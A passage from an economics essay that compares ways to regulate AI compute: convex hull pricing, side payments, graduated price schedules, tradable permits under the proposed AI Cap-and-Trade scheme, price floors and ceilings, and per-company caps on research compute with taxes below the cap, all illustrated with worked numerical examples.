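|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull pricing | $1,436 | $203 | $1,272 |
| Separate prices for yes-or-no decisions | $10,364 | $3,387 | $0 |
| Smallest losses to cover | $210 billion | $0 | $110 billion |
| Combined rule | $12,022 | $0 | $191 |

The huge figures in the third row arise because many sets of prices leave nobody with a loss, and the software happened to pick an extreme one. Ahunbay and colleagues propose the combined rule in the last row, which takes account of both losses and small adjustments. It suits electricity markets, where operators usually compensate companies only for losses and fine those that depart from the plan.

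A compute regulator would probably care more about the first column, which includes what developers could gain by using more than their assigned amount. A regulator that could reliably fine developers for exceeding that amount would already have a quota system. Convex hull pricing seems the better fit because it keeps the gain from overuse as small as possible.

More divisible demand also reduces side payments. Stevens and colleagues studied financial traders in PJM, the largest American electricity market. These traders bet on the difference between the day-ahead price and the real-time price, and the market can accept any fraction of their bids. When PJM introduced a fee on their trades in 2020, trading fell sharply and real-time side payments rose by 80 percent. Stevens and colleagues explain this with a model in which traders help the operator plan ahead, so it starts fewer expensive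 power stations at short notice. Traders might likewise help developers plan their use of compute, but they don't run chips themselves, so they could not use the compute left idle by a missing training run.

### Schedules and side payments together

*Optimal Pricing in Markets with Non-Convex Costs*, by Azizan, Su and colleagues, combines a graduated schedule with side payments. In its model, an operator buys a fixed amount from suppliers and knows all their costs. The operator chooses a type of price schedule, such as one with two or three rates, then looks for the quantities, rates and side payments that minimise its total payment. Each supplier must find its assigned quantity at least as profitable as any other quantity.

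A solution always exists if the operator can use "dictatorial" prices, as Azizan and colleagues call them. These cover a supplier's cost at the assigned quantity and never pay more than its cost at any other quantity. The equivalent for compute is the steep schedule that works like a quota. Milder schedules need side payments, but in tests on a version of Scarf's factories, each extra rate reduced them. With four rates, they were lower than under convex hull pricing.

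The time needed to find an approximate solution grows only in proportion to the number of suppliers. But each extra number in the schedule multiplies the upper bound on that time by 1/ε, where ε is the error the operator accepts, so an error of 0.01 multiplies it by 100. The larger obstacle for compute is that the operator must know everyone's costs. Azizan and colleagues assume it does, and leave out the problem of getting companies to reveal them.

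### Tradable permits

With permits, the regulator fixes the number of units and doesn't need to know what they are worth. But if it issues 15 permits, and A and B each need 10 for their runs, no permit price clears the market, just as no uniform price on compute enforces a target of 15. A ends up running alone and 5 permits go unused, so the load stays under the cap but is 10 instead of 15.

The price of a permit can also be a poor guide to the value of compute. If each developer receives 7.5 free permits, A needs another 2.5 and would pay up to 60 for them, or 24 each. B can't run without buying permits from A, so it might sell its own for much less. The price depends on how well they bargain, and it could reach 24 even though a unit of compute is worth only 6 to A on average.

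But permits can succeed where a uniform price fails. With 4 permits, the developer choosing between 0, 4 and 10 units trains the small model, because it isn't allowed to train the large one. Two such developers with 7 permits each can also reach a total load of 14, which no uniform price would achieve. One trains the small model and sells the 3 permits it doesn't need to the other, which then has 10 and trains the large model, worth 38 more than the small one.

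If developers always found the most valuable deal, permits would reach every target that a common price schedule can reach, and the regulator wouldn't have to work out the schedule. But this depends on a handful of rivals being willing to trade. If the seller would lose more than 38 in business to the buyer's large model, the two couldn't agree on a price for the seller's 3 spare permits, and the load would stay at 8.

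Permit systems often let companies save unused permits for later, and Bornstein and Bedi would allow this too. If developers save the 5 spare permits in the example, they have 20 the next year, enough for both A and B to run. Total use over the two years is then 30, as planned, but use in the second year exceeds the yearly limit.

### What AI Cap-and-Trade would cap

Bornstein and Bedi would require permits only for running finished models for users. They consider a limit on all AI development unrealistic and harmful to research. Each year, a company would receive free permits according to the formula

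permits = recent operations × benchmark × assistance factor.

The benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the public body running the system can, for example, raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish violations. Carbon markets in the European Union, China, California and South Korea also give away many permits, mainly to discourage companies from moving elsewhere.

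In their model, a company that uses x operations loses 1/x^k because its model is imperfect, and pays a for each operation. It therefore chooses

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits trade at a price of b per operation, the a in this formula becomes a + b, because a company that uses a permit, even one it received for free, gives up the chance to sell it. The company then uses less compute whenever b is positive, which is Bornstein and Bedi's main result. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, its use falls from 10 to 7.1.

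The number of permits doesn't appear in the formula, because the model takes their price as given. In a real market with a fixed number of permits, the price would adjust until companies wanted exactly that number. Cutting the use of identical companies in the example from 10 to 5 would require b to be 0.03, which would raise the full cost of an operation fourfold.

The free allocation also weakens the incentive to use less. If a company's chips just meet the benchmark, each operation it performs this year earns it roughly one more permit in a later year, so extra use costs it little in the long run. The one-year model doesn't capture this. A stricter benchmark may not reduce operations either, though Bornstein and Bedi expect it to. If the benchmark and the company's power use per operation both fall by 20 percent, the company gets 20 percent fewer permits but can still perform as many operations.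 The scheme would encourage efficient chips and software, but a regulator with a target for total compute would need to issue a fixed number of permits, each covering a set number of operations or chip-hours.

### Price floors and ceilings

A regulator can limit how far the price of permits moves. It can set a *price ceiling* by selling extra permits whenever the market price would rise above a chosen level, and a *price floor* by holding permits back whenever the price would fall below a lower one. California's carbon market has both.

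Suppose again that demand is 6 units higher or lower than the expected 24 − 3λ, with equal probability. The table compares a fixed price of 4, a supply of 12 permits, and 12 permits with a price floor of 3 and a price ceiling of 5.

| | Load, low demand | Load, high demand | Price, low demand | Price, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 6 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Permits | 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
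| Permits with floor and ceiling | 9 | 15 | 3 | 5 |

Permits with a price floor and ceiling can do better than either a fixed price or permits alone. Suppose marginal harm is 4 at a load of 12 and rises by 1/3 with each further unit. A fixed price and a fixed number of permits then do equally well on average, by Weitzman's comparison. Adding the floor and ceiling to the permits improves the result by 3, because the load can respond to changes in demand but swings less than it would under a fixed price.

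These limits don't help with lumpy demand. If A and B share 15 permits and the price ceiling is below 4, the regulator has to sell 5 more permits, and the load is 20. With a higher ceiling, the load stays at 10. A price ceiling also defeats the purpose of the cap if exceeding the cap would be catastrophic.

A price floor is useful when the regulator has issued too many permits. In the first period of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, companies emitted less than their permits allowed. They couldn't carry the spare permits into the next period, and the price fell almost to zero. In the terms used for compute, the target was only weakly enforceable. The cap held, but by the end it was hardly changing what companies did. With a floor, the regulator would have withdrawn some permits, and emissions would have fallen further below the original cap.

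### Capping research and taxing below the cap

Bornstein and Bedi would leave research alone, whereas felipecalerof would limit it directly if AI progress had to slow down. Better algorithms come mostly out of research and development, so felipecalerof treats the compute that goes into it as the closest thing to a speed control. The proposal has three layers:

- a yearly cap on the research compute of each company, which rises over time;
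- a tax below the cap, which starts above a threshold that spares small companies and becomes steeper as use grows; and
- a limit on the size of any single training run.

A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. A separate tax on the use of the most capable models would address unemployment.

felipecalerof considers tradable permits but doubts that they suit AI. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while an operation in frontier research may be much more dangerous than one at a start-up. If the start-up sold its permits to a leading developer, the load would stay the same but the danger could increase. A regulator could respond by requiring two permits for each unit of frontier research, or by creating a separate market for research compute. Either way, it would have to tell research apart from other uses.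 felipecalerof suggests checking a company's figures by subtracting the compute that serves customers from its total, but acknowledges that a company could disguise research as customer use.

A cap on each company limits the total load only if the number of companies is fixed. With a cap of 5 units each, three developers can use at most 15 units, but six can use 30. felipecalerof adds that such caps would restrain only the leaders and let others catch up, which makes some risks worse. Progress could also continue through published research, in which case the whole field might need a cap.

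Combining a cap with a price can keep one developer from using too much of the total, which a uniform price alone can't do. Of the three developers with curved values, the first uses 6 of the 12 units at a price of 4. If the regulator considers that too dangerous, it can cap each developer at 5 units and lower the price to 3.5. The developers then use 5, 4.5 and 2.5 units, so the load is still 12. Total value falls only from 76 to 75.25, and the regulator doesn't need a different price for each company.

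The limit on single runs can also remove a jump in demand. Suppose no run may use more than 8 units, which rules out the developer's large model. The developer can then only train the small model or use nothing, and a uniform price of 2 is enough to make it use 4 units. It can't avoid the limit by splitting into affiliates, because the limit applies to each run regardless of which company pays for it. The developer could still try to pass off one long run as two short ones by saving a partly trained model and continuing later, so the regulator would have to add up all the compute that went into each model.
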